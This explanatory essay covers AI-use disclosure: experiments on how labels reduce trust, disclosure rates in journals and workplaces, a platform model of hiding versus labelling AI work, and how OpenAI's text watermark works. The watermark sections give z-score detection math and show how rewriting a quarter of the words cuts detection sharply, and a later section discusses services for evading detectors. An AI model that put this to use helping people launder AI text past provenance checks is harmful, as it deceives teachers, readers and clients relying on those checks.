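Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who like new technology or think AI is accurate, but people who often used AI themselves still trusted others less for using it.

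### Legitimacy as an explanation

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning how proper someone's conduct seems in a given setting. Students expect a professor to read their essays, so a professor who mentions using AI draws attention to a broken expectation. Breaking such an expectation loses much more trust than meeting it earns.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tested this account in a preregistered experiment. The 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse whose managing director had written a colleague's dismissal letter. Some saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the rest saw no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

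That is a fall of 15%, but the percentage depends on the scale. If the lowest possible score was 1, the director's trust score fell by 24% of the most it could have fallen. The margin of error for the fall is also wide, from 0.04 to 0.82 points. A dismissal letter is an extreme case, because most people would expect a manager to write one personally.

Schilke and Reimann propose that AI use first seems unusual, which makes the director seem less committed and less authentic, and that this lowers trust. When they analysed commitment on its own, the estimated loss of trust through lower perceived commitment was 0.63 points, more than the entire fall in trust. Perceived effort played a similar part in the creative-writing experiments. But Schilke and Reimann measured these perceptions without changing them, so, as they acknowledge, the order of the steps remains unproven.

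If the account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. But even frequent AI users, who must be familiar with it, trust others less for using it, which suggests that this could take a while.

### The chance of discovery at which silence stops paying

Disclosure costs some trust for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out and a larger amount if somebody does. If *D* is the loss from disclosing, *E* the loss from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure, silence costs *p* × *E* on average. The two choices cost the same when:

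*p* = *D* ÷ *E*

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did, so the break-even chance of being found out is below 100%. Ober's figures of 16 to 20% cover only disclosure, so we can't use them to narrow it further. The break-even chance would be 50% if exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, and 25% if it reduced trust four times as much.

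*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports another experiment, which measured both losses. It showed 1,500 American adults health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some messages carried a notice that AI had edited or generated them, some denied AI use and some said nothing. Another group read the messages without a notice and then learned of news reports that the CDC had used AI for messages like these and had decided not to disclose it. All the messages were real CDC posts, and as far as the researchers knew, none had involved AI.

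On a seven-point scale, the early notice lowered trust in the CDC by 0.01 points and the later news lowered it by 0.51. These figures give a break-even chance, though not a precise one:

1. Taken at face value, 0.01 ÷ 0.51 is about 2%, so silence would pay only if discovery were very unlikely.
2. The margin of error on the 0.01 is about 0.16. If early disclosure really cost 0.17, the break-even chance would be about 33%.
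3. The early notice also made the messages themselves 0.18 points less credible. Suppose exposure would do the same, and the CDC cares equally about both scores. Disclosure then costs 0.19 and exposure 0.69, so the break-even chance is about 28%.

The experiment may overstate how much being found out damages trust. Participants rated the CDC soon after reading that it had deliberately kept quiet about using AI, whereas real customers may never see the news or may forget it. The two teams also got different results for disclosure itself. It barely reduced trust in the CDC, but Schilke and Reimann found that it considerably reduced trust in professors and designers. This may be because a small notice can't damage an established agency's reputation, while people judging a stranger have little other information.

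Long and colleagues also report that the notice reduced what people learned by 17%. The figure matches a 17% fall in the odds of answering a question correctly, which is a smaller effect than a 17% fall in the number of correct answers. Participants averaged 6.3 correct answers out of eight, so the notice lowered the average score by only about a quarter of a question.

The break-even chance applies to one piece of work, but people who hide AI use usually do it repeatedly. A designer who hides it in 20 projects, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery, has about a one-in-three chance of being caught at least once. One discovery could make clients doubt the other 19 projects.

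### What authors do when journals ask

Few academic papers disclose AI use, even though most leading journals require it, and hardly anyone checks. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy in January 2025. Nearly all of those policies allowed AI but required authors to declare it. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI use.

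The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025. He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it. This ratio is rough because their method estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains and cannot identify individual papers. They looked for declarations only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form.

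Journals with AI policies published two-thirds of the papers that declared AI use. Since these journals made up about 70% of the sample, a policy does not seem to make authors more likely to declare. AI text also spread equally fast in journals with and without policies.

How a publisher asks about AI use seems to affect how often authors disclose it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found AI declarations in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, up from 1.1% the year before. The share was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript. It was 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and zero at two chemistry publishers. Some authors who declare nothing may not have seen a clear request to do so.

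Detector results are similar in medicine. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, although few acknowledged using AI. The detector wrongly flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT became popular. It also flagged only 40% of the papers that declared AI use, perhaps because their authors had used it lightly, so the true share could be well above 11.2%.

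*AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that economists writing alone disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. Solo authors have nobody to share the blame with, so fear of blame does not fully explain why some authors don't disclose. A team may stay silent because one member objects to disclosing.

Newspapers are closer to a consumer market, since readers often pay for them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 186,000 articles through Pangram, the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used on novels. Pangram flagged about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI.

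### What workers tell employers and clients

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use and presenting AI work as their own, according to TechInformed. The 57% is presumably a share of employees who use AI, because Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees intentionally use it.

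KPMG (2025) reports that 51% of respondents in Australia had "presented AI-generated content as their own", which could mean anything from sending one AI-drafted email to submitting an entire AI-written report. Some of them may not have broken any rules, though 44% said they had used AI in ways that did.

For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers. Sixteen disclosed AI use only if a client asked, three avoided disclosing it at all, and five were open about it from the start. The rest decided case by case or added reassurances about human control. The researchers then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients.

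| View | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| AI use is allowed | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| There is no need to disclose it | 53.8% | 40.7% |
| Freelancers should disclose it unasked (for freelancers: would do so) | 8.6% | 25.9% |

Most freelancers stayed silent because they thought AI was too common to mention, not out of fear. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually spot it anyway, but clients were much less sure that they could.

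When a client's policy banned AI, freelancers often saw a reason to say nothing about using it, since disclosure would prove that they had broken the rule. They were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI.

### How shops differ from workplaces

None of these studies measures how many sales a shop would lose if customers discovered its hidden AI use. A client hires a designer partly for the designer's judgment, and a student depends on a professor's, but someone buying a lamp mostly needs it to match the picture. Buyers also may not know who made the picture, and a seller who loses buyers' trust can reopen under another name, as a novelist can take a new pen name.

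Being found out can still seriously harm a seller whose customers follow a particular maker or brand. It can also lead to refunds and bad reviews, which a trust scale does not measure.

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content, and it shows the disclosures to buyers. By February 2026, more than 10,000 games had one. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared reviews of such games with reviews of games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which software builds levels or worlds from rules. Players recommended the games with AI disclosures less often, and many saw the use of AI as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game.

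The label may not have caused the difference, because the AI games may have been smaller or worse. Among paid games, those with AI cost $10.23 on average and the others $14.70. Players had typically spent 148 minutes on an AI game before reviewing it, compared with 370 for the others. Still, Steam shows that a shop can get thousands of sellers to disclose AI use publicly, whereas Amazon keeps authors' declarations private.

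### Whether silence deceives

Many freelancers compare AI to ordinary software. One told Hwang and colleagues that "there shouldn't be a surprise if you use Microsoft Office at work". On this view, customers pay for a result, and a seller who is responsible for its quality doesn't need to list the tools used to make it.

The opposing view is that some buyers care who made a work, and not disclosing AI use lets them believe something false. A reader who buys a memoir expects that a person lived it and chose the words. Many of Gallegos and colleagues' participants assumed that a human had written an unlabelled message, so leaving off a label can mislead people without any false statement.

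*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When a writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. Writers, who would bear the disclosure penalty, are therefore poor judges of whether their audience wants to know.

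The comparison with a spellchecker works best for help that buyers wouldn't care about. The IAB's advertising framework likewise reserves labels for AI use that could mislead consumers. It doesn't automatically call for them for routine production help, according to The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*.

Consumer-protection law draws a similar line. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers omissions, if they hide information that the average consumer needs and are likely to change a buying decision. How these tests apply to a seller depends on what the seller does:

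- **Silence** is the hardest case. The lamp seller who posts an unlabelled picture of a real lamp, accurate in every detail, has probably misled nobody about the purchase. A seller of "original illustrations" who says nothing about AI is in a weaker position, because the description already suggests a human artist.
- **A false claim of human authorship**, such as "hand-drawn by our artist", is the clearest violation. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the EU directive bans false statements that are likely to change a buying decision.
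- **Removing marks** has no rule of its own in either of these general laws. Stripping a watermark changes nothing that a shopper sees, so the legal question is still what the listing leads buyers to believe. But a seller who went to that trouble will find it hard to argue that the origin was too trivial to mention.

Evidence that buyers avoid content labelled as AI-made could help a regulator act against sellers who hide their use of AI. If a label would cut sales by a third, the use of AI clearly matters to buyers, which makes it harder to justify leaving the label off. The sellers who gain most from hiding it therefore have the weakest legal defence.

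Lying about AI use may gain a seller little more than staying silent. In the CDC experiment, denying AI use made messages only 0.07 points more credible than saying nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the car-sales site, however, crediting a human editor was associated with higher sales than saying nothing. Sellers are probably more tempted to lie where buyers already suspect AI.

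### How silence can sustain itself

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists factors that may influence the decision, including the chance of detection, the likely penalties and how often other writers disclose. A novelist who sees thousands of competing books without an AI notice may reasonably conclude that nobody expects one.

Hiding AI use also makes it look rarer than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 designers use AI and five say so. A client who relies on what designers say will think AI use is unusual, and by Schilke and Reimann's account, unusual conduct is what starts the loss of trust. The five lose trust by disclosing, so some of them stop, and the next designer to mention AI stands out even more. If 50 of the 60 disclosed, no single disclosure would stand out.

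Suspicion reduces the incentive to hide AI use, because a label does a seller less harm when shoppers already suspect every unlabelled picture. Long and colleagues found that people did not suspect AI in professional-looking health messages, which would make it safe to say nothing and keep the norm of not disclosing AI use in place. In markets full of obvious AI pictures, suspicion may already be strong enough to weaken that norm.

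A disclosure rule can remove the incentive to hide AI use only if most people obey it. Schilke and Reimann warn that when a rule is weakly enforced, people who comply lose others' trust while everyone else stays silent. They recommend strong enforcement and a campaign to present AI use as normal.

Even widespread disclosure can become an empty routine. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same AI statement, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Because a stock sentence is so common, authors probably lose little trust by using it, but readers also learn almost nothing from it about how any one paper was written.

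## A model of when creators disclose AI use

When a rule requires creators to label AI work, they can label it, hide their use of AI, or stop using AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra modeled this choice mathematically in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026). In their model, a platform such as YouTube shares revenue with creators. The platform first decides whether to require labels and how heavily to punish creators who leave them off. Each creator then makes one piece of work in whichever way pays best, and viewers respond to what they see.

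### The three payoffs

The model has eight quantities. All amounts of money are in units of the revenue from one human-made work, so a cost of 0.5 means half that revenue.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Quality of AI work, where human work is 1 | 1 |
| *f* | Share of its value that viewers still credit to AI work when it has a label | 0 to 1 |
| *k* | Share of that reduced value that survives when the platform exposes hidden AI use | 0.8 |
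| β | Detection accuracy: the chance that the platform's detector judges a work correctly | 0.6 |
| *p* | Penalty for hidden AI use, such as lower ranking or lost advertising income | 0 |
| *r* | The platform's commission | 0.3 |
| *c* | Cost of making the work by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost of AI work as a share of *c* | 0.2 |

Creators differ only in *f*, which depends on their audience. People who follow someone's personal essays may lose most of their interest if they learn that AI wrote them (a low *f*), while people watching a spreadsheet tutorial may hardly care (a high *f*). The model assumes that creators' values of *f* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

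A creator's profit from each option is:

- Human work: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- Hidden AI: (1 − *r*) × [β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c*
- Disclosed AI: (1 − *r*) × *fv* − δ*c*

The payoff from hiding AI use depends on whether the detector catches it. If it does, viewers mark the work down once for being AI-made and again for the concealment, and the creator incurs the penalty. If it doesn't, the work earns its full value *v*.

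### A worked example

Wu and colleagues' charts use the table's values of *k*, β, *r* and *c*. The other values and the arithmetic that follows are added for illustration. In this example, AI work is as good as human work and costs a fifth as much, and the creator faces no penalty for hiding it.

1. Human work earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, whatever the audience.
2. Hidden AI earns 0.7 × (0.48*f* + 0.4) − 0.1, which is 0.336*f* + 0.18.
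3. Disclosed AI earns 0.7*f* − 0.1.
4. Hidden AI beats human work when *f* is above about 0.06.
5. Disclosed AI beats hidden AI when *f* is above about 0.77.

In the model, 6% of creators work by hand, 71% hide their AI use, and 23% disclose it. The creators who disclose have the audiences that mind AI use least.

Economists seem to behave similarly. *AI and the research assistant* found that about four in five AI disclosures in economics papers covered tasks such as coding, data work or analysis, and most of the rest covered only writing. Of the papers whose prose a detector flagged as AI-like, only about one in eight disclosed any AI use. This fits the model if readers mind AI prose more than AI coding, though the detector may have flagged some prose written entirely by people.

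Changing one value at a time shows what drives each choice.

| Change to the example | Work by hand | Hide AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| Penalty of 0.30 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Detection accuracy of 0.9 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Exposed work keeps 40% of its labelled value, not 80% | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| AI quality of 0.7 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| AI quality of 1.2 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
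| AI costs half as much as human work | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Commission of 45% | 0% | 77% | 23% |

With either a penalty of 0.30 or a detection accuracy of 0.9, every creator in the model has at least one honest option with a higher payoff than hiding AI use. Creators then choose between human work and disclosed AI, and the choice switches at an *f* of about 0.43.

Better or cheaper AI leads fewer creators to make human work, but without a penalty, it doesn't change how many disclose AI use. A higher commission also discourages human work, because it cuts the creator's revenue but not the cost of making the work.

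The choice between hiding and disclosing AI use rests on the earlier comparison of disclosure with exposure. Disclosure loses a share 1 − *f* of the work's value, and exposure loses 1 − *fk*. If there is no penalty, hiding and disclosing earn the same when the chance of being caught, β, equals (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *fk*). If a label cost a creator 6% of revenue, about the size of the fall in story ratings, *f* would be 0.94, and hiding would earn more only if the chance of being caught were below about 24%.

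This suggests that the model gets the amount of hiding wrong in two ways. It spreads *f* evenly from 0 to 1, so a label halves the value of the average AI work. Most experiments have found a far smaller drop, so the model makes hiding look too attractive. But it also assumes that detection is right more than half the time. The chance of exposure is much lower on Amazon, where buyers almost never learn which novels contain AI text. With a 5% chance of being caught, nobody in the example would work by hand, and about 99% of creators would hide their AI use.

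### When a platform gains from requiring labels

"Optimal" in the paper's title means most profitable for the platform. The platform takes a share of revenue but pays none of the production costs, so it gains nothing when a creator saves money by using AI. Without a disclosure rule, the platform still labels the AI work it detects, but the creator faces no penalty or extra loss of trust. A creator with an *f* of 0.2 then makes more profit with AI (0.26) than by hand (0.20), even though the AI work brings in only about half as much revenue. A disclosure rule can push such creators back to human work.

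| Policy in the example | Average revenue per work | Creators' average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure rule | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Disclosure rule, no penalty | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Disclosure rule, penalty of 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

A disclosure rule without a penalty is worse for the platform than no rule, because most creators still hide their AI use and those who are caught lose their viewers' trust. With a penalty of 0.30, which is also the platform's best choice in this case under the paper's formula, revenue is 15% higher than with no rule.

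If AI gets much better, passing a quality of about 1.30 in the example, the platform earns more without the disclosure rule. Unlabelled AI work then attracts viewers better than human work does, so labelling it loses more value than the rule preserves by keeping some creators working by hand.

Cost savings also have to be moderate. At an AI quality of 1.2, the platform wants the rule only if AI work costs between about 9% and 72% as much as human work. If AI is cheaper than that, creators with unsympathetic audiences keep using it even with a label, so the rule mostly lowers the value of their work. If AI saves little, creators use it only where it earns good revenue anyway, so the rule prevents little harmful use.

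Wu and colleagues also say that a platform should avoid the rule when AI quality is low, because the rule would discourage AI use without much benefit. Their equations support a weaker claim. The lower limit is the quality at which creators start using AI, about 0.43 in the example. Below it, a disclosure rule does no harm because creators don't use AI.

### Why better AI weakens enforcement

Better AI makes it more tempting for creators to hide their AI use, so the platform at first has to penalize hiding more. In the example, the most profitable penalty rises from 0.30 when AI matches human work to about 0.50 when AI quality reaches 1.3. Between 1.3 and about 1.5, the platform keeps the penalty at 0.50 even though some creators now hide their AI use, because a higher penalty would also drive away AI work that viewers like. Above about 1.5, the platform sets the penalty to zero, because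 it earns more when viewers mistake popular AI work for human work than when creators label it honestly.

However, this platform would prefer to drop the rule at 1.30. The later stages therefore describe a platform that must keep the rule, perhaps because the law requires it, and can choose only how strictly to enforce it. Such a platform would have a reason to keep the rule formally but catch few people who break it.

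The platform would also have no profit motive to build a better detector. Wu and colleagues find that, under a disclosure rule, more accurate detection doesn't change the platform's profit while the penalty already stops creators from hiding AI use. Once AI is good enough that some creators hide it anyway, more accurate detection reduces the platform's profit.

### Why creators as a group lose

In the example, the rule with a penalty of 0.30 reduces creators' total profit by about 20%. Creators lose more than twice as much as the platform gains.

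In *How to Disclose?*, Wang (2026) found that after the crowdfunding site Kickstarter made AI disclosure mandatory, projects that involved AI raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. The declines were smaller for projects whose disclosures were explicit and seemed authentic.

Wang's figures cover only projects that involved AI. Wu and colleagues' result covers all creators, but it follows almost inevitably from their assumption that a human work earns the same revenue however many AI works surround it. Under that assumption, labels on rivals' work cannot help a human illustrator, and the rule cannot make any creator better off. In a real market, creators compete for the same viewers. If labels led some viewers to choose human work, human creators could gain part of what AI users lost.

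### Evading detection

The model treats detection accuracy as fixed. Suppose instead that creators could buy a service that cut the chance of being caught from 60% to 10%. With the penalty at 0.30, a creator with an *f* of 0.43 could earn about 0.53 by hiding AI, before paying for the service, compared with 0.20 from either honest option. The creator would therefore be willing to pay up to 0.33 for the service, or two-thirds of what making the work by hand would cost. A penalty strong enough to stop hiding in the model would thus create a market for services that help creators avoid detection.

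*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a digital art platform where something like this seems to have happened. When the platform first required artists to disclose AI use, fewer of them evaded the labels. It then began to label AI work automatically, using metadata (information stored with an image file) to detect it. Evasion rose again as artists adapted to the predictable checks. The researchers compared behaviour around the date of each change, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

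The model also assumes that human creators wrongly accused of using AI always appeal and win at no cost. This protects them, because a detector that is right 60% of the time wrongly flags 40% of human work. If an appeal cost 0.05, a tenth of the cost of making the work, the average profit from human work in the first example would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. Hiding AI use would then be at least as profitable as human work for every creator, even with the most hostile audience.

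### Viewers who never suspect

The least realistic assumption is that viewers value every unlabelled work as if they were sure a human made it. In the first example, 83% of the works without a label are hidden AI that the detector missed. If viewers knew this and adjusted for it, they would value an unlabelled work by a creator with an *f* of 0.5 at about 0.59 instead of 1. Hiding AI would then bring in 0.47 on average, less than the 0.50 from disclosing it, so this creator would disclose.

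But the same suspicion would hurt a creator who worked by hand for the same audience. Their work would also be worth 0.59, leaving them 0.41 after the platform's commission, which would not cover their costs of 0.50.

Real viewers are somewhere between total trust and perfect calculation. Like Dibia's reviewers, they suspect some kinds of work more than others. Du and colleagues found that unlabelled works on the art platform got more engagement and sales after automatic labelling began. The researchers think viewers had started to treat the lack of a label as a sign of human work. That would benefit human artists, contrary to the model, but also anyone who had learned to evade the detector.

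The penalty for labeling content as AI-made may depend on how much human work is left. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same Airbnb host profiles as written by AI or by people. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. If AI became good enough to replace human work entirely, as it eventually does in the model, viewers might stop minding the label, which would give creators less reason to hide AI use.

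### Why silence does not give hidden AI away

A classic argument in economics suggests that hiding bad news should be impossible. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, in equal numbers, and can prove the quality to buyers for free:

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 3. The seller of a 5 does better by disclosing.
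2. Silence now means a quality between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so the seller of a 4 discloses too.
3. The average falls to 2, so the seller of a 3 discloses, and then the seller of a 2.
4. Only the seller of a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers correctly assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

If this worked for AI, novelists who used none would prove it. Those who used it only for proofreading would then prove that, and readers would conclude that AI had written any novel without a statement, so a disclosure rule would be unnecessary.

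The argument requires sellers to be able to prove good news, in this case that a person did the work. A novelist can write "no AI used" on the sales page, but so can someone who generated the whole book. If readers cannot tell the two apart, the honest statement gains the novelist little, and the first step of the argument fails. Readers can believe the bad news, an author's admission of using AI, because few would invent an admission that loses them sales.

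Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people believe such denials. Workers in Britain earned up to £1 by counting small pictures in a grid, and most could look up an AI model's answers. Another 491 people then learned how often a worker had used the AI, either from the actual record or from the worker's own report. They could spend up to 40p of their own money, and each penny destroyed 5p of the worker's bonus.

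On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had relied on AI for every task. They punished workers who said they had used no AI more than workers whose record showed they had used none, so an honest denial can protect a worker less than proof does. But among the heaviest users, those who reported their own use lost less than those whose record revealed it. The task had a correct answer and no artistic value, so these effects may differ in size for novels or pictures.

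Proof would not be enough if buyers failed to think through what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play the game with the numbers 1 to 5 for 45 rounds. One player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Reporting was free, but players still withheld numbers that, in theory, they should have reported. Many guessers assumed that the hidden numbers were much higher than they were, which made silence profitable. They received no feedback between rounds, much like readers who never learn whether AI wrote a novel.

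Sellers also need to know what their audience considers good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about an audience's preferences as a reason to disclose nothing. An illustrator whose clients include both AI enthusiasts and people who refuse to buy AI work might reasonably avoid saying whether they use AI.

Jin and colleagues made silence more informative by telling the guessers what share of players had reported each number. Guesses improved, and more players disclosed. A platform could likewise publish what share of creators of AI work label it, but it would first have to find out how many don't. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that disclosure becomes informative only when something such as audits or legal liability backs it.

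## OpenAI's unreleased watermark for ChatGPT text

In Wu and colleagues' model, detection accuracy is fixed, but an AI company can raise it by watermarking all the text its AI writes. OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text ready by about mid-2023 but did not release it. The company did not start watermarking text until October 2026, using a newer method, and does so by default only in the European Union, where the law now requires it.

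### The watermark and the surveys

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, designed the original watermark in autumn 2022 while working with OpenAI. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he recalls that Hendrik Kirchner of OpenAI then built and tested it. OpenAI's first public tool, released in January 2023, was instead a classifier, software that guessed from the text alone whether AI had written it. In a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, OpenAI (2024) explains that it withdrew the tool that July because the classifier was often wrong and people might rely on it for serious decisions despite the warnings.

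The Wall Street Journal revealed the watermark on 4 August 2024, in an article by Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the main findings. OpenAI's staff had debated the watermark for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the Journal. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective, but only "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". That figure means little unless we know how much text is enough, and whether it is the share of ChatGPT's text that was detected or the share of human text that was correctly left unflagged.

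The Journal also obtained the results of two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024), in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes:

- People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by a margin of four to one.
- Among ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations of using AI.
- Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

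The worldwide survey may be the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study, which also dates from 2023.

The public and ChatGPT's users have conflicting interests, like the lamp buyer and the lamp seller. Teachers, readers and clients would like to know where a text came from, but some of OpenAI's customers would rather they didn't.

### How a text watermark works

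A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random using those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence that pick.

The green-list version, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, is the easiest to follow:

1. Before each pick, the software combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to sort the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sorting looks random and changes from token to token, but anyone with the key can repeat it.
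2. The software makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model picks as usual.
3. To check a text later, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts how many tokens are green.

If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, about that share of the tokens in an ordinary text will be green by luck. A watermarked text has more. The detector measures the surplus with a z-score:

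*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the number of green ones. Suppose the lamp seller asks a chatbot for a 200-token product description, about 150 words. Half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector finds 130 green tokens.

1. Luck alone would give 0.5 × 200 = 100 green tokens.
2. The text has 30 more than that.
3. The usual random variation, the bottom half of the formula, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.07.
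4. So *z* = 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2.

Fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts of this length would score this high by chance. Running the detector doesn't require knowing the text's topic or the prompt that produced it.

Aaronson's design replaces the random number used to choose each word with one calculated from the key and the preceding words, leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone with a record of the game could work out that they came from pi.

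OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, changes the odds of each word without determining which one is chosen. Its lead author, Xiang Li, gives an example in Fan (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. In some earlier designs, the key and the preceding words determined the next word, so a user who asked the same question twice could get much the same answer. textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up.

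### Short texts and rewritten ones

A detector looks for a surplus of green tokens, so a text must be long enough for that surplus to stand out from chance. With the same 65% of tokens green, a text of 50 tokens has a *z* of only 2.1, which about one in 60 ordinary texts would reach. Quadrupling the length doubles the score, so at 800 tokens *z* is 8.5.

Rewriting weakens the signal because a word that a person adds is green only by chance. The new word can also change the green list for the next word, so the detector may no longer count that next word as green. If the seller rewrites the lamp description until only 110 of its 200 tokens are green, *z* falls to 1.4, and about one in 12 ordinary texts would score at least that high.

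OpenAI's figures for textGrain show that detection improves with longer passages and worsens as more words are changed. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector, when set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts by mistake, finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. In another test on 400-token passages, Fan reports, detection fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words had changed, and to 17% when a quarter had.

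A watermark is harder to detect when the model has few words to choose from. After "2 + 2 =", a model has only one sensible continuation, so mathematics and much computer code carry a weaker signal than essays do. Anthropic notes that when Claude, its chatbot, corrects only the grammar in someone's draft, the person has chosen nearly all the words, and the corrections may be too few to detect. A translation is easier to detect because the model chooses every word. This matters because readers in the creative-writing experiments gave people no credit for having written part of a story themselves, and a watermark would often fail to identify the writers who used AI least.

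### How often an accusation would be wrong

The 69% who expected false accusations had reason to, though the number would depend on the detector's threshold. Suppose a school checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, 100 of them watermarked, using a detector with OpenAI's published error rates for psychology texts. It correctly flags 80 passages and wrongly flags nine of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten is false. If only ten of the 1,000 passages are watermarked, it correctly flags eight and wrongly flags about ten, so most accusations are false.

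A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer ordinary texts but misses more watermarked ones. In the green-list example, requiring a *z* of at least 4 would wrongly flag only about 32 of every million ordinary texts. But it would miss around 40% of watermarked texts like the lamp description, because their scores vary around 4.2 and many fall just below 4. OpenAI warned in its August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* that even a low error rate produces many errors when people check large volumes of text.

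### Competition between two providers

The survey question about watermarks was about a situation where ChatGPT had one "and a rival didn't". The effect of OpenAI's choice therefore depends on what its competitors do. The table below illustrates this with invented figures, in which OpenAI and one rival each start with 100 units of use. A provider that watermarks alone loses 10 units to the other, as would happen if 30% of its users moved a third of their work. If both watermark, users have no reason to switch, and each provider gains 3 units because schools and publishers become more willing to allow chatbots.

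| | Rival watermarks | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI watermarks | OpenAI 103, rival 103 | OpenAI 90, rival 110 |
| OpenAI does not | OpenAI 110, rival 90 | OpenAI 100, rival 100 |

OpenAI does better by not watermarking, whatever its rival does. It gets 110 rather than 103 if the rival watermarks, and 100 rather than 90 if the rival doesn't. The rival faces the same figures, so neither watermarks and both get 100, although both would prefer the 103 they would get if they both watermarked. A promise to watermark together wouldn't be enough by itself, since each would gain 7 units by breaking it.

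A legal penalty worth more than 10 units for not watermarking would make watermarking a provider's better choice, whatever its rival did. Aaronson hoped California would solve the problem this way, but the state's rule covered only audio and visual content. The European Union has since required machine-readable marks on text as well.

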